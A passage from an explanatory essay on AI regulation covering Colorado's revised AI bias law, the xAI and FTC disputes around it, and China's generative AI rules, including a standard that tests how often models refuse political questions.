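Colorado then replaced the law. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the state House passed the new version, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives people information and rights when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but maintains that the new version raises many of the same concerns, partly because an AI company can be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use its product.

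The court has not ruled on xAI's main claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the original law, after Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for more time. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until 14 days after the court decided whether to block the law. PPC Land's timeline, which runs to the end of July, lists no such decision and describes the pause as also covering amended versions of the law.

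Under either version, Colorado's attorney general and the courts would decide whether a company had discriminated, not whether Grok was right about the minimum wage. A Republican legislature might well have kept a ban on discrimination in hiring, because federal law has had one since 1964 under presidents of both parties, but it would probably have dropped the exemption for efforts to increase diversity.

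### Accuracy and official values in China

China's rules also require accuracy, along with loyalty to the state's values. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that undermines the state or the socialist system. They must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable, and training data more truthful, objective and diverse.

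An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires developers only to take effective measures toward this. The government did not soften the requirement to uphold official values in the same way.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document showing how developers can test for compliance. A developer prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these. It therefore has to give acceptable answers about the political system, whereas an American model might comply with a subject-matter rule by refusing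 to discuss politics.

Accuracy would rarely conflict with official values in a question about the minimum wage in Shanghai, but it does in a question about how many people the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An accurate answer would give the range of estimates and explain why the number is uncertain. Chinese chatbots usually decline to discuss the killings, which satisfies the censors but gives the user no information.

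Companies can challenge the official view under the American measures, unlike under the Chinese rules. A vendor that loses a federal contract can sell its model elsewhere, and a company that the FTC accuses of deception can defend itself in an independent court. A Chinese provider has no comparable way to argue that the Communist Party is wrong about history. It is also of little use to ask whether a Chinese rule would read the same under another party, because no other party can win power.

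Official positions can change even without an election. In late 2022, China's government abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls within a few weeks, and state media switched from emphasising the danger of the Omicron variant to emphasising how mild it was. A chatbot that took its facts from state media would have reversed its advice too.
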